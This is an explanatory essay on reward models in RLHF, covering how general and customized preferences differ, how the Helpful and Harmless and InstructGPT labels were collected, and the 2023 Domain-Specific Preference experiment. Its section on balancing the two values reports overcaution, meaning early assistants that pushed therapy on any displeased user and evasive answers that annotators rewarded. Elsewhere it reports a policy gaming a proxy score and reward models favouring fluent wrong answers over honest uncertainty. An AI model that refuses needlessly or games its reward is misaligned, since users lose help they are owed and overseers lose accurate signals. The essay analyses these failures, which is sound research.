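# General and customized preferences in reward modelling for language models

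## What a reward model learns, and the two kinds of preference

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model further to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained in this last step is called the policy.

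The method suits requests that have no correct answer to check. For example, Lambert asked two assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote respectable poems, neither of which is objectively better. For tasks where a program can verify the result, developers have added a separate kind of reinforcement learning that doesn't use human preferences. RLHF is still used for much of the rest, mainly style, tone and other qualities that people can recognize more easily than they can specify. People also disagree about these qualities, but a reward model gives each response only one score.

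### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the one a person preferred. That person is usually an annotator, who is paid or invited to label pairs.

To turn labels into scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparison that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, a positive number, and takes the chance that a judge picks item A over item B to be A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can take any value, the formula becomes

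P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. (Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives the right-hand side.) Only the gap between the two scores matters: add 5 to both and the prediction stays the same. The added amount may even differ from prompt to prompt, as Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, point out, so in theory a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe give no ground for ranking the poem above the recipe.

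Take a gap of 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that the judge will pick A in 73% of comparisons. Training checks such predictions against the labels by means of the ranking loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with the natural logarithm. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the gap runs the wrong way and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores cost 0.69 whatever the label. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to bring down the average loss over all the pairs, and the pull from each pair is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome: 0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second.

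Developers build a reward model from a pretrained language model, because scoring an answer requires understanding it. They add a small linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. They then test the model on preference pairs held back from training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would average 50%.

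The formula doesn't require the labels to come from one person, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the Bradley–Terry model as a model of "the" human labeller, who may be noisy or unreliable. On that reading, a 73% preference for A means that one labeller chooses A 73% of the time. The same percentage can also arise when 73% of annotators always prefer A and 27% always prefer B. In both cases, the average loss is lowest when A's score is 1 higher than B's. A pooled reward model, which is trained on everyone's preference pairs without any record of who gave which label, therefore ends up with the same scores in both cases and treats disagreement between people as if it were noise within one person.

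When there are more than two answers, pooling preferences is a kind of election. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model implicitly aggregates people's differing preferences by the Borda rule. Under this rule, an option earns points for every option that a voter ranks below it. The Borda rule is defensible, but developers who fit a reward model have seldom chosen it deliberately.

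### How the score steers the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what the developers want. A policy optimized too strongly for the score can produce answers that score well without being good, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

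Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy. It draws N answers to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. According to Lambert, chat products often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, which use extra computation on each question.

Both methods turn a probability into something close to a decision. In the divided population above, the reward gap of 1 means that more than a quarter of the annotators prefer B. Best-of-N discards that information and keeps A for every user whenever A and B are the two candidates. Reinforcement learning also favors A, but less absolutely, because the penalty preserves some of the policy's original variety. So the policy can fail to give a minority the responses it prefers even when the reward model's predictions clearly reflect that minority's preferences.

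### General and customized preferences

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) named the two kinds of preference in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. General preferences are those "that satisfy the universal human values", such as preferences for helpful or harmless answers. Customized preferences are those "related to a subgroup of people or a particular scenario". They wrote that general preferences had attracted increasing attention, while customized ones remained unexplored.

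Their example is a person who asks which films are the most valuable. At a film seminar, this person may want an analysis of acting, cinematography or music. At a business event, they might prefer to hear about the films' commercial value. The preferred answer depends on the setting, but a reward model that is given only the question, not the setting, has to give each answer a single score.

The example involves one person in two scenarios and no subgroup. The definition mentions subgroups and scenarios but not individuals, although Cheng and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that each individual can have unique preferences. "Customized" therefore has to cover what physicians as a group want from a medical answer, what almost anybody wants when preparing for a business meeting, and what one particular reader likes. These can vary independently. Physicians differ among themselves, and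 each sometimes needs an answer for a colleague and sometimes for a patient. In their own dataset, Cheng and colleagues use four application domains to stand for groups of people, because collecting preference labels from different people would have been far harder. That choice is understandable, but it replaces the harder senses of "customized" with the easiest one, preferences that vary by scenario.

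### What a prompt can carry

A customized preference that depends on the user's scenario is the easy case, because the user can often describe the scenario in the prompt. If the user adds "I am preparing a talk for a film seminar", the customized preference becomes an ordinary preference about a longer prompt, which a pooled reward model can in principle handle.

Pitis and colleagues tested how far this works. They had GPT-4 Turbo generate preference pairs that nobody could label without more information. One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer's stated focus is nutrition and history, and the other's is economics. The first is better for a student writing for a nutrition class, and the second for a student entering a business studies competition. Without the scenario, UltraRM, a reward model with no special training for the task, reached a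 pairwise accuracy of 52%, close to chance, as intended. Its accuracy was 77% with the scenario in the prompt and 88% with a one-sentence criterion of what the answer should do. A smaller reward model that they fine-tuned on such pairs reached 96% with scenarios. The pairs are synthetic and deliberately easy to judge once the scenario is known (human checkers agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a small sample), so the improvement from adding context matters more than the absolute accuracies.

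They then replaced the scenario with a user profile, a description of the user from which preferences may be inferred. GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test pairs from the perspectives of five invented users. The fine-tuned model matched 80% of these labels with the right profile and 53% with no profile. A profile has to cover every prompt, and it leaves much more open than a scenario written for one prompt. When the profile had to be inferred from the user's earlier choices, accuracy was 64% after two choices and 76% after 32.

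An inequality in the same paper shows where the difficulty lies. Let Δ(c) be the true gap in value between two answers in the user's actual context c, let Δ̂ be the reward model's estimate of such a gap, and let ĉ be the context that the model assumes. Then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|.

The first term on the right is the error in judging the answers when the context is known. The second is the error from assuming the wrong context, which disappears if the user states the full scenario. Users rarely do this for personal taste, since they do not begin each request by describing what they like and often could not describe it. Lambert refers to the "often inexpressible nature" of an individual's preferences. A personalized reward model, whose score also depends on which user is asking, has to get information about the user's tastes from somewhere other than the prompt.

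A user's request can state the scenario but leave out the preference that depends on it. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who wants help writing a paper. If the co-author is Dr. Chen, the text should stay with classical methods, because the two have quarrelled about this before. If it is Dr. Park, who advocates computational methods, the text should embrace them. The request names the co-author but doesn't mention methods, so the connection can be learned only from earlier conversations. The example shows that a scenario can matter to one person in a way that it matters to nobody else. In 756 simulated cases, none of ten language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall in inferring the preference from eight past sessions. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better.

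The difference between modelling a subgroup and modelling a person can also be small. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue that using a single judge model for everyone implicitly assumes that all users share one notion of a good experience, and they give their own reward model a profile of the user. The profile covers feedback habits, age, device price tier, intensity of use, life stage, region and education. Each is recorded as a coarse category, which helps to protect privacy. A profile of a well-educated, working-age city dweller with a high-end phone and a critical disposition describes a fairly small subgroup, but not yet an individual.

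### Two doubts about the line

The definition of general preferences rests on "universal human values", but no part of the training procedure measures universality. Hasanaliyev and colleagues explain that a higher score means an answer is more likely to be preferred by the raters who produced the data. "Universal" may therefore mean only "held by most of the annotators". Many recent reward models are general-purpose in the sense that they can score a wide range of tasks, but a model that handles code, essays and medical advice can still reflect the tastes of a few dozen contractors.

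Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of only about 65% between human annotators on preference pairs, so we can extrapolate from annotators' choices with less confidence than if they were nearly unanimous. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, 65% agreement would mean that about 77% of people preferred one response and 23% preferred the other. Some of the minority labels will be mistakes, but the others reflect real preferences that the majority outvotes in a "general" dataset.

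Cheng and colleagues suggest a better criterion in passing when they say that general preferences can be collected across different groups of people and various scenarios. One can turn this into a test by calling a preference for answer A over answer B general if the label stays the same whoever gives it and whatever the answer is for, and customized if some person or scenario reverses it. This is close to Amartya Sen's distinction, adopted by Pitis and colleagues, between "basic" value judgments, which are supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones. Pitis and colleagues think that many preference queries, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments. For example, the better answer to a technical question depends on the reader's education, and the better answer about etiquette depends on where the reader lives. If they are right, much of any general dataset consists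 of customized preferences whose scenario nobody wrote down, and the reward model learns the annotators' guesses about the missing scenario along with the labels.

The test is too strict if taken literally, because almost no preference holds in "all conceivable circumstances". Even the preference for good answers over bad ones reverses if the user is collecting bad answers as a warning to others, an instruction that Pitis and colleagues tried on their models. Generality is better treated as a matter of degree that depends on how many people and ordinary purposes a label holds for.

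The other doubt is that whether a preference counts as general or customized depends on how abstractly we describe it. Almost everyone wants a clear answer, so the preference for clarity is general, but its content is customized because what is clear depends on the reader. An explanation that is clear to a physician may be opaque to the patient, and one that is clear to the patient may waste the physician's time. In the film example, the person in each room wants a helpful answer, and helpfulness is on Cheng and colleagues' list of general preferences, so we could count either one general preference or two customized ones.

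I do not think this removes the distinction, but it does shift it to the level of pairs. A reward model of the kind described above trains on pairs, not on that sentence about clarity, and we can ask whether the label on a pair reverses.

Users often disagree about whether a long, information-dense answer is better than a short one, but almost never about whether a coherent answer is better than gibberish. Hong and colleagues note that one user may value the length that another finds unnecessary. The distinction between general and customized preferences therefore holds up reasonably well for particular pairs of answers. It is much weaker as a way to sort values into universal and special ones, because "helpful" and "clear" belong to both groups.

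### Personalization and pluralism

Personalization and pluralistic alignment deal with the same differences between people, but neither term corresponds exactly to "customized". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey from October 2026, separates the two fields by their aims. Personalization concerns whether an answer suits a particular individual, while pluralistic alignment concerns how a model represents the preferences of many people. Pluralistic alignment takes several forms. A model can cover the range of views that people actually support on a contested question (Overton pluralism), follow a perspective that somebody specifies (steerable pluralism), or reproduce the frequencies with which a population gives each response (distributional pluralism).

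Each form also requires deciding whose preferences count. The survey allows for a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. It treats the single person as an adjacent topic, because a model can predict one user's choices well and still represent the wider population badly. A model can also match a population's response frequencies without suiting any particular user.

A model can also be right about a population but wrong about its subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where people choose option A with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. A model that swaps these probabilities still correctly predicts an even split overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

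In these terms, a subgroup's customized preferences fall under steerable pluralism, and a single person's fall under personalization. Scenarios fit less well, because the survey's list of whose preferences count is a list of populations, and the same person attends both the film seminar and the business event. A model that changes its output when given a subgroup's name may only be following a stereotype, so the survey requires evidence from members of the group to show otherwise. This requirement also applies to customized reward models.

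## Why general preferences came first: the Helpful and Harmless data

Cheng and colleagues took many of their general preferences from data that the AI company Anthropic had collected for a chat assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the full collection of about 118,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness. The preferences became "general" because the researchers pooled the choices of a fairly small group of people and trained reward models on the result, without testing whether the preferences were universal.

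### How Anthropic collected the labels

Annotators chatted with a language model, asking for help with any task that can be done entirely in text, such as editing a document or talking through a decision. At each turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that answer. To collect the harmlessness data, annotators tried to provoke bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer. The other answer then counted as the better one.

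In both tasks the annotator was also the user. A worker who asked for help with her own email, for example, chose the version she liked for a purpose that only she fully knew. Her choice comes close to a customized preference by Cheng and colleagues' definition, but it lost its connection to her when it was pooled with everyone else's choices.

Anthropic collected the data from a narrow pool of workers. It recruited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and others on the freelancing site Upwork. When the researchers reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep by reading the workers' conversations, because they suspected that people who write well and raise interesting subjects also judge answers well. Of the 28 selected workers in a demographic survey,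 19 were white, 20 had a college or graduate degree, and none was 55 or older.

Bai and colleagues say they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit. But they did tell workers not to reward an assistant for inventing facts or websites, or for claiming to have pets and a son, and said it should help as a friend or an expert would. The longer instructions add that someone describing a difficult personal situation may need empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise answer. So even the guidance for general helpfulness contained preferences that depend on the scenario.

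Each pair normally has one label because the person in the conversation made the choice. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, also describes one crowdworker labelling each pair. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers discarded pairs with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. As a result, readers can't tell from a pair whether a second person would have chosen differently, and the close calls, where disagreement was most likely, are mostly missing.

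### Two general values in conflict

Helpfulness and harmlessness are Cheng and colleagues' two main examples of general preferences, but they conflict. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 pairs, ranging from pure helpfulness data to pure harmlessness data. A model trained on only one quality had a pairwise accuracy far below chance on the other, meaning it usually ranked the worse answer higher. A reward model that has learned to favor full, practical answers will presumably score a workable robbery plan above a refusal.

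Training on both kinds of data largely fixed the scoring problem. The request usually shows which standard applies, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model in effect classifies the request and then scores the answer by the matching standard. Larger models did this better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness pairs ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

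The policy was harder to balance. Some early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to how they collected the labels. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on harmlessness. Because workers had steered their conversations towards the more harmful answer, the data also contained few sophisticated replies to bad requests, such as ones that explain the problem and try to change the user's mind. *Constitutional AI* adds that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Anthropic partly corrected the balance by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

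To make the correction, somebody had to decide how to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness, and "universal human values" do not settle that. OpenAI's researchers faced the same problem when training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that their annotators prioritized helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The researchers also expected different applications to need different thresholds for refusing a request. People who value both helpfulness and harmlessness can still want different balances between them, depending on who they are and what the answer is for.

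### What the agreement figures mean

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers rather than the contractors, who had to infer what each customer wanted. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt.

OpenAI also screened its contractors in a way that Anthropic did not. The researchers labelled a set of examples themselves and measured how often each candidate's labels matched theirs. They applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better. Candidates also had to write good answers to delicate prompts and say which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognize.

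The two papers report these rates of agreement on preferences:

| Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers (Bai and colleagues) | about 63% |
| InstructGPT's screened annotators, with one another (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% |
| Unscreened annotators from the same vendors, with one another (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% |
| Researchers with one another, in earlier work on summaries (cited by Ouyang and colleagues) | 73% |

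The 63% isn't comparable to the other figures because it measures agreement between two groups of people rather than among members of one group. It also rests on about 320 pairs that Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample. We therefore can't conclude from it that Anthropic's crowdworkers disagreed with one another more than OpenAI's contractors did. On summaries, researchers who knew the task well still disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons, so annotators' inexperience can't fully explain the disagreement.

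A 72.6% agreement rate between people is compatible with very different patterns of preference. Ignoring ties, if every pair of answers divides people in the same proportion, about 84% prefer one answer and 16% the other (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), so every preference is fairly general. But two people would also agree about 73% of the time if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 55% (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.73). Almost half of the preferences would then be completely general, and the rest wouldn't be general at all.

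A reward model's accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases either. The best possible pooled reward model always predicts the majority choice, so it would match 84% of individual labels in the first case and about 73% in the second. OpenAI's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they were trained on, which is well below the best possible accuracy in the first case and almost equal to it in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated labels on the same pair.

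Ouyang and colleagues tested generality more directly in one experiment. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy on the held-out group was 69.6%, only 2.8 percentage points lower than on the groups the models were trained on. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the whole pool, which is the best evidence in either paper that pooled labels capture shared preferences. But the pool was unusual. The annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey were under 35. The experiment didn't test whether the models also predict the preferences of people who differ from all five groups in the same way.

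Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had aligned their models with the stated preferences of a particular set of annotators and researchers, not with any broader notion of "human values". OpenAI likewise acknowledged that its procedure did not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

### Why the field settled on one standard

In March 2022, eighteen months before Cheng and colleagues called customized preferences unexplored, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that nobody can align a system with everyone's preferences at once, and suggested training models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups. Several practical considerations still favored a single standard, though only some appear in the papers as reasons.

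Cost is the best documented reason for starting with general preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that most of their comparisons had only one label "for cost reasons", although they knew that repeated labels would help reveal where people disagree. Pooling labels saves money because each label improves the reward model for everybody. If a developer collected 100 comparisons from each of 1,000 users, the total would approach the size of Anthropic's helpfulness data, but each user's reward model would have only 100 comparisons to learn from.

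One set of labels can also serve many tasks. Bai and colleagues wanted "simple and universal techniques", and they found that large reward models trained on a mixture of their own data and comparisons of summaries did as well on each as specialized models. Cheng and colleagues note that customized preferences have to come from a particular person or domain. The papers document the advantage of reusing labels across tasks, but it is an assumption that the same labels serve every user, and OpenAI's experiments tested it only on other contractors.

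Screening annotators for agreement may have made preferences look more uniform than they are, but it can't explain the Helpful and Harmless data, because Anthropic didn't screen this way. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the training method, describes two standard criteria for keeping an annotator: agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts. The effect of these criteria on dissent is an inference. A person with consistent but unusual tastes can fail an agreement test just as a careless person can. Anthropic's experience makes this effect more plausible. When its workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often chose difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a filter based on agreement would have penalized them for their choice of topic. OpenAI's figures fit the inference less well, since its unscreened annotators agreed with one another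 more often than the screened ones. Perhaps OpenAI's screening for sensitivity to many groups selected annotators with more varied judgments.

Datasets often leave out who gave each label. Cheng and colleagues describe each item in the Helpful and Harmless data as a query and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Without even an anonymous code for the annotator, nobody can group one person's choices together to train a personalized reward model. The omission is documented, but how much it discouraged research on customized preferences is a matter of inference.

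Companies' products probably also favored general preferences, though this is an inference from how chat assistants reached the public. A company that offers one default model needs a single score to train it, and has little use for a second set of preferences until it can serve a second kind of answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the resulting mismatch, in which a limited pool of annotators shapes one reward model that then affects billions of users.

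Benchmarks probably strengthened the habit of judging answers by a single standard. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, measures pairwise accuracy. RewardBench 2 (2025) is harder, and most of its prompts require the model to pick the one good answer from four. Neither benchmark gives the reward model information about the user. This works well when the other three answers contain factual errors, but a reward model that learned that some users like short answers and others like long ones would score no higher on either benchmark. The single standard is documented in the benchmarks' design, but their influence on what researchers chose to study is an inference.

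A simpler explanation, also an inference, is that the language models of 2022 made many mistakes that almost any reader would object to, so general preferences offered the largest improvements. Bai and colleagues' results give some indication of how this changes as models improve. Their last reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the initial assistant, 70% on pairs in which Best-of-N had selected the answers, and 67% on pairs from assistants trained with reinforcement learning. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of distinguishing among good answers. Differences of taste may also contribute, since they matter more when both answers are competent, although annotators have little chance to express them when the answers are nearly identical.

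### Is the disagreement noise?

Besides being convenient, pooling preferences from many annotators averages out their disagreements. This is an advantage if most of the disagreement comes from haste and error, because a personalized reward model would learn each person's mistakes. For example, Anthropic's workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, even though the instructions warned them about invented websites. A reward model that learned this preference would not benefit any user.

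The example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because many people made the same error. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but preserves those that many people share. Bai and colleagues' reward models strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". Noisy labels are therefore as much a reason to check labels more carefully as to pool them.

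To find out how much of the disagreement is error, researchers need several labels for each pair and a way to identify why people differed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements by cause in datasets with several annotators per pair. Most came from sources such as underspecified prompts and differences in the style of the answers, rather than from annotation errors. Both of these kinds of disagreement reflect customized preferences. The film question is an example of an underspecified prompt, and disagreement about style is closer to personal taste.

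Safety ratings are a harder test, because harmlessness is the most plausible candidate for a universal preference. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) designed the DICES dataset to compare safety ratings across groups. Many raters judged the same conversations, and the dataset records their gender, age and ethnicity. The Helpful and Harmless data doesn't allow this comparison, because Anthropic's survey of its workers was anonymous and doesn't show who chose which answer.

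Gârbacea cites studies in which models predicted the majority's judgments well but systematically mispredicted annotators in the minority, and concludes that the disagreement reflects real diversity. The mispredictions alone don't establish this, since a model that follows the majority will also mispredict people who are wrong. The evidence would be stronger if the same people, or members of the same group, departed from the majority in the same direction on new examples, because random error would not produce that pattern.

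Even if the disagreement is real, some shared standards may deserve priority because satisfying one user's preference can harm other people, as when a user wants help robbing a bank. Ouyang and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern, noting that models made for particular groups could still affect the rest of society. Gârbacea argues for personalization but accepts this point, and proposes keeping universal safety constraints while models adapt to legitimate differences between users. This concern supports a general standard for what an assistant must refuse, but it gives much less support to a general standard for how long, formal or technical an answer should be. Reward models trained on pooled labels impose both.

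### How attention has shifted since 2023

Three years ago, Cheng and colleagues wrote that customized preferences were unexplored. There has since been enough research to support surveys, such as Wu and Bodhwani's, and newer benchmarks devoted to customized preferences.

The references in Gârbacea's 2026 position paper give a rough idea of the timing. Its section on systems that adapt to a user's changing needs cites 12 works: one from 2023, two from 2024, five from 2025 and four from 2026. The 2026 count is incomplete because the paper appeared that year. These citations cover a single topic in one paper, and Gârbacea had reason to cite recent work on personalization. The section also doesn't cover research on general preferences, so the count doesn't measure what share of the field this literature makes up.

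Training practice seems to have changed less than the research literature. Gârbacea still describes learning from aggregated preferences as the dominant approach in 2026. The paper cites two works, from 2025 and 2026, for personalized reward models, which divide a score into a part shared by everyone and a part specific to the user.

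## The Domain-Specific Preference experiment of 2023

Cheng and colleagues trained reward models first on general preferences and then on customized ones, to see whether a model could learn what one group likes without getting worse at recognizing answers that almost everyone likes. Because customized preference labels were scarce, they built their own dataset, Domain-Specific Preference (DSP). This training order did well in their tests. But the customized labels came from ChatGPT, so the experiment is better evidence about how to train such models than about what different groups of people want.

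### Four roles and sixteen comparisons

The prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-3. Cheng and colleagues selected 13,000 instructions that needed no extra input text and had ChatGPT answer each one in four roles. It played an experienced researcher who speaks logically and rigorously for the Academy domain, a decisive corporate manager for Business, a witty talk-show host for Entertainment, and a poet for Literature & Art. Each role description included three sample sentences, such as the host's "What is a room with no walls? A mushroom." Cheng and colleagues kept Alpaca's own answer as a fifth, "normal" answer.

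The labels then followed automatically. In the Academy domain, the researcher's answer counts as better than the manager's, the host's, the poet's and the original answer. The other three domains work the same way, so each instruction yields four preference pairs per domain, or 16 in total, and the full dataset has 52,000 pairs per domain. Cheng and colleagues held back 5% of the pairs, roughly 2,600 per domain, for testing.

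One instruction asks for a ten-word sentence beginning with "I love". The poet's response is about "the poetry of raindrops on my window pane", and the host's is about laughter, especially at his own expense. The poet's response wins under the Literature & Art labels, and the host's under the Entertainment labels.

### Why one reward model cannot fit the labels

Any two domains disagree about their own two answers. The Academy labels put the researcher's answer above the manager's, and the Business labels put the manager's above the researcher's. Four domains can be paired in six ways, so 12 of the 16 comparisons consist of six pairs of answers that carry both labels. A pooled reward model gives each answer one score and can satisfy only one of the two labels each time. The other four comparisons set a domain's answer against the original, and the model can satisfy all of them by giving the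 original the lowest score. Its best possible result is therefore

(6 + 4) / 16 = 10/16 = 62.5%.

A larger network or more data of the same kind can't raise this limit. For any one instruction, accuracy also differs between domains. If the model ranks the researcher's answer first, followed by the manager's, the host's, the poet's and the original, it gets all four Academy comparisons right, three of the Business ones, two of the Entertainment ones and one of the Literature & Art ones.

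The ranking loss doesn't favor any such order. If the data contain both labels for two answers whose scores differ by d, the combined loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is lowest when d is zero. Training therefore pulls the four role-played answers towards equal scores and pushes all of them above the original answer. The four domains share only a preference for ChatGPT's answers over GPT-3's. This is the only general preference in the dataset, if a general preference is one whose label stays the same whoever gives it.

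The ceiling assumes that each domain supplies the same number of labels. If one group supplies most of them, a pooled model can do better overall by fitting that group. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) reused the DSP data with some preference styles more common than others. A reward model trained with the standard ranking loss was 71.7% accurate overall. It was 78.8% accurate on majority styles but 31.5% accurate on minority styles, where it usually ranked the two answers the wrong way round. These figures imply that about 85% of the test comparisons came from the majority.

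### Training in three stages

Cheng and colleagues avoided the contradiction by training a separate reward model for each domain. Each model needed its own labels, and real customized labels would be scarce, so they had each model learn as much as possible from general data before training it on any customized pairs.

Cheng and colleagues compared two base language models, LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B, a version of it further trained on the Alpaca instructions and answers. In the next stage, general fine-tuning, they added a scoring layer and trained the model on general preference pairs with the ranking loss. One version used only Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, about 91,000 pairs in the copy they used. Another also used WebGPT, which contains 19,600 pairs of answers scored by annotators, and GPT-4-LLM, which contains answers from three language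 models to the Alpaca instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers in GPT-4-LLM, so some of the "general" labels came from a language model too.

In the final stage, customized fine-tuning, they continued training the general reward model on pairs from one domain. This order also suits an organization that can obtain a general reward model but not the private data it was trained on.

The difficulty is that both kinds of preference depend on the same parameters. Changes that improve the model's accuracy on the poet's answers can undo some of what it learned from the general data. To limit this, Cheng and colleagues tried adding an imitation loss, which they took from work by Askell and colleagues in 2021:

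total loss = ranking loss + μ × imitation loss,

imitation loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens).

The sum runs over the words, or parts of words, in the prompt and the preferred answer. The reward model keeps its original ability to predict the next word, and the imitation loss is high when the model gives the preferred answer a low probability. The weight μ sets how much the imitation loss counts, and at μ = 0 only the ranking loss remains. The imitation loss doesn't use the rejected answer, so it doesn't teach the model to compare answers. It presumably helps because a model that must still predict text loses less of its knowledge of language.

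### What the models gained

The table shows pairwise accuracy on the held-out DSP pairs, in percent, for the reward models built on LLaMA-7B.

| General training | Customized training | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature & Art | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ranking loss | 73.87 | 72.33 | 85.27 | 80.11 | 77.89 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Ranking loss | 80.94 | 78.16 | 88.29 | 84.91 | 83.07 |
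| Helpful and Harmless | Ranking and imitation loss (μ = 0.1) | 81.28 | 78.12 | 87.76 | 84.45 | 82.90 |
| All general data | Ranking loss | 81.39 | 76.00 | 87.61 | 83.62 | 82.16 |

Training on the general Helpful and Harmless data raised the average by about five points, even though those data have nothing to do with the roles ChatGPT played, such as researcher or poet. Academy gained the most (7.1 points) and Entertainment the least (3.0). General and domain-specific preferences must therefore require some of the same skills from a reward model, even if only the ability to compare two answers to the same prompt.

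Adding more general data, from WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM, reduced average accuracy by 0.9 points, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the quality of the general data matters as well as the amount. The 0.17-point difference with the imitation loss is too small to interpret, since it amounts to about 18 of roughly 10,400 test comparisons. The choice of base model mattered more. Alpaca-7B started level with LLaMA-7B, at 77.91%, but reached only 80.35% after training on the Helpful and Harmless data. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's earlier training had fitted it too closely to GPT-3's answers.

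### What the models lost

Averaging the four domains' results on each general test set shows how much customization reduces general performance. All figures in this table are percentages. The two "before" columns are for the general reward models, and the others are for the models after customized fine-tuning.

| Test set | Helpful and Harmless only: before | After, μ = 0 | After, μ = 0.1 | After, μ = 1 | All general data: before | After, μ = 0 |
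|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 73.0 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| Harmless | 72.5 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| WebGPT | 64.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 71.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4-LLM | 90.8 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| DSP, own domain | – | 83.1 | 82.9 | 78.9 | – | 82.2 |

Customization reduced accuracy only slightly on helpfulness and not at all on harmlessness. The largest loss was on GPT-4-LLM, where accuracy fell by 13 points for the Entertainment model but by less than two for the Literature & Art model. Learning to favor a comedian's answers apparently made the Entertainment model worse at predicting which answer GPT-4 would rate higher.

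More general data cut the drop on GPT-4-LLM from 5.4 points to 0.3. The other drops hardly changed. Helpfulness fell by 1.5 points instead of 1.7, and WebGPT fell by about 3.3 points in both cases. The model trained on all the data still finished well ahead on WebGPT because it had started from a higher score.

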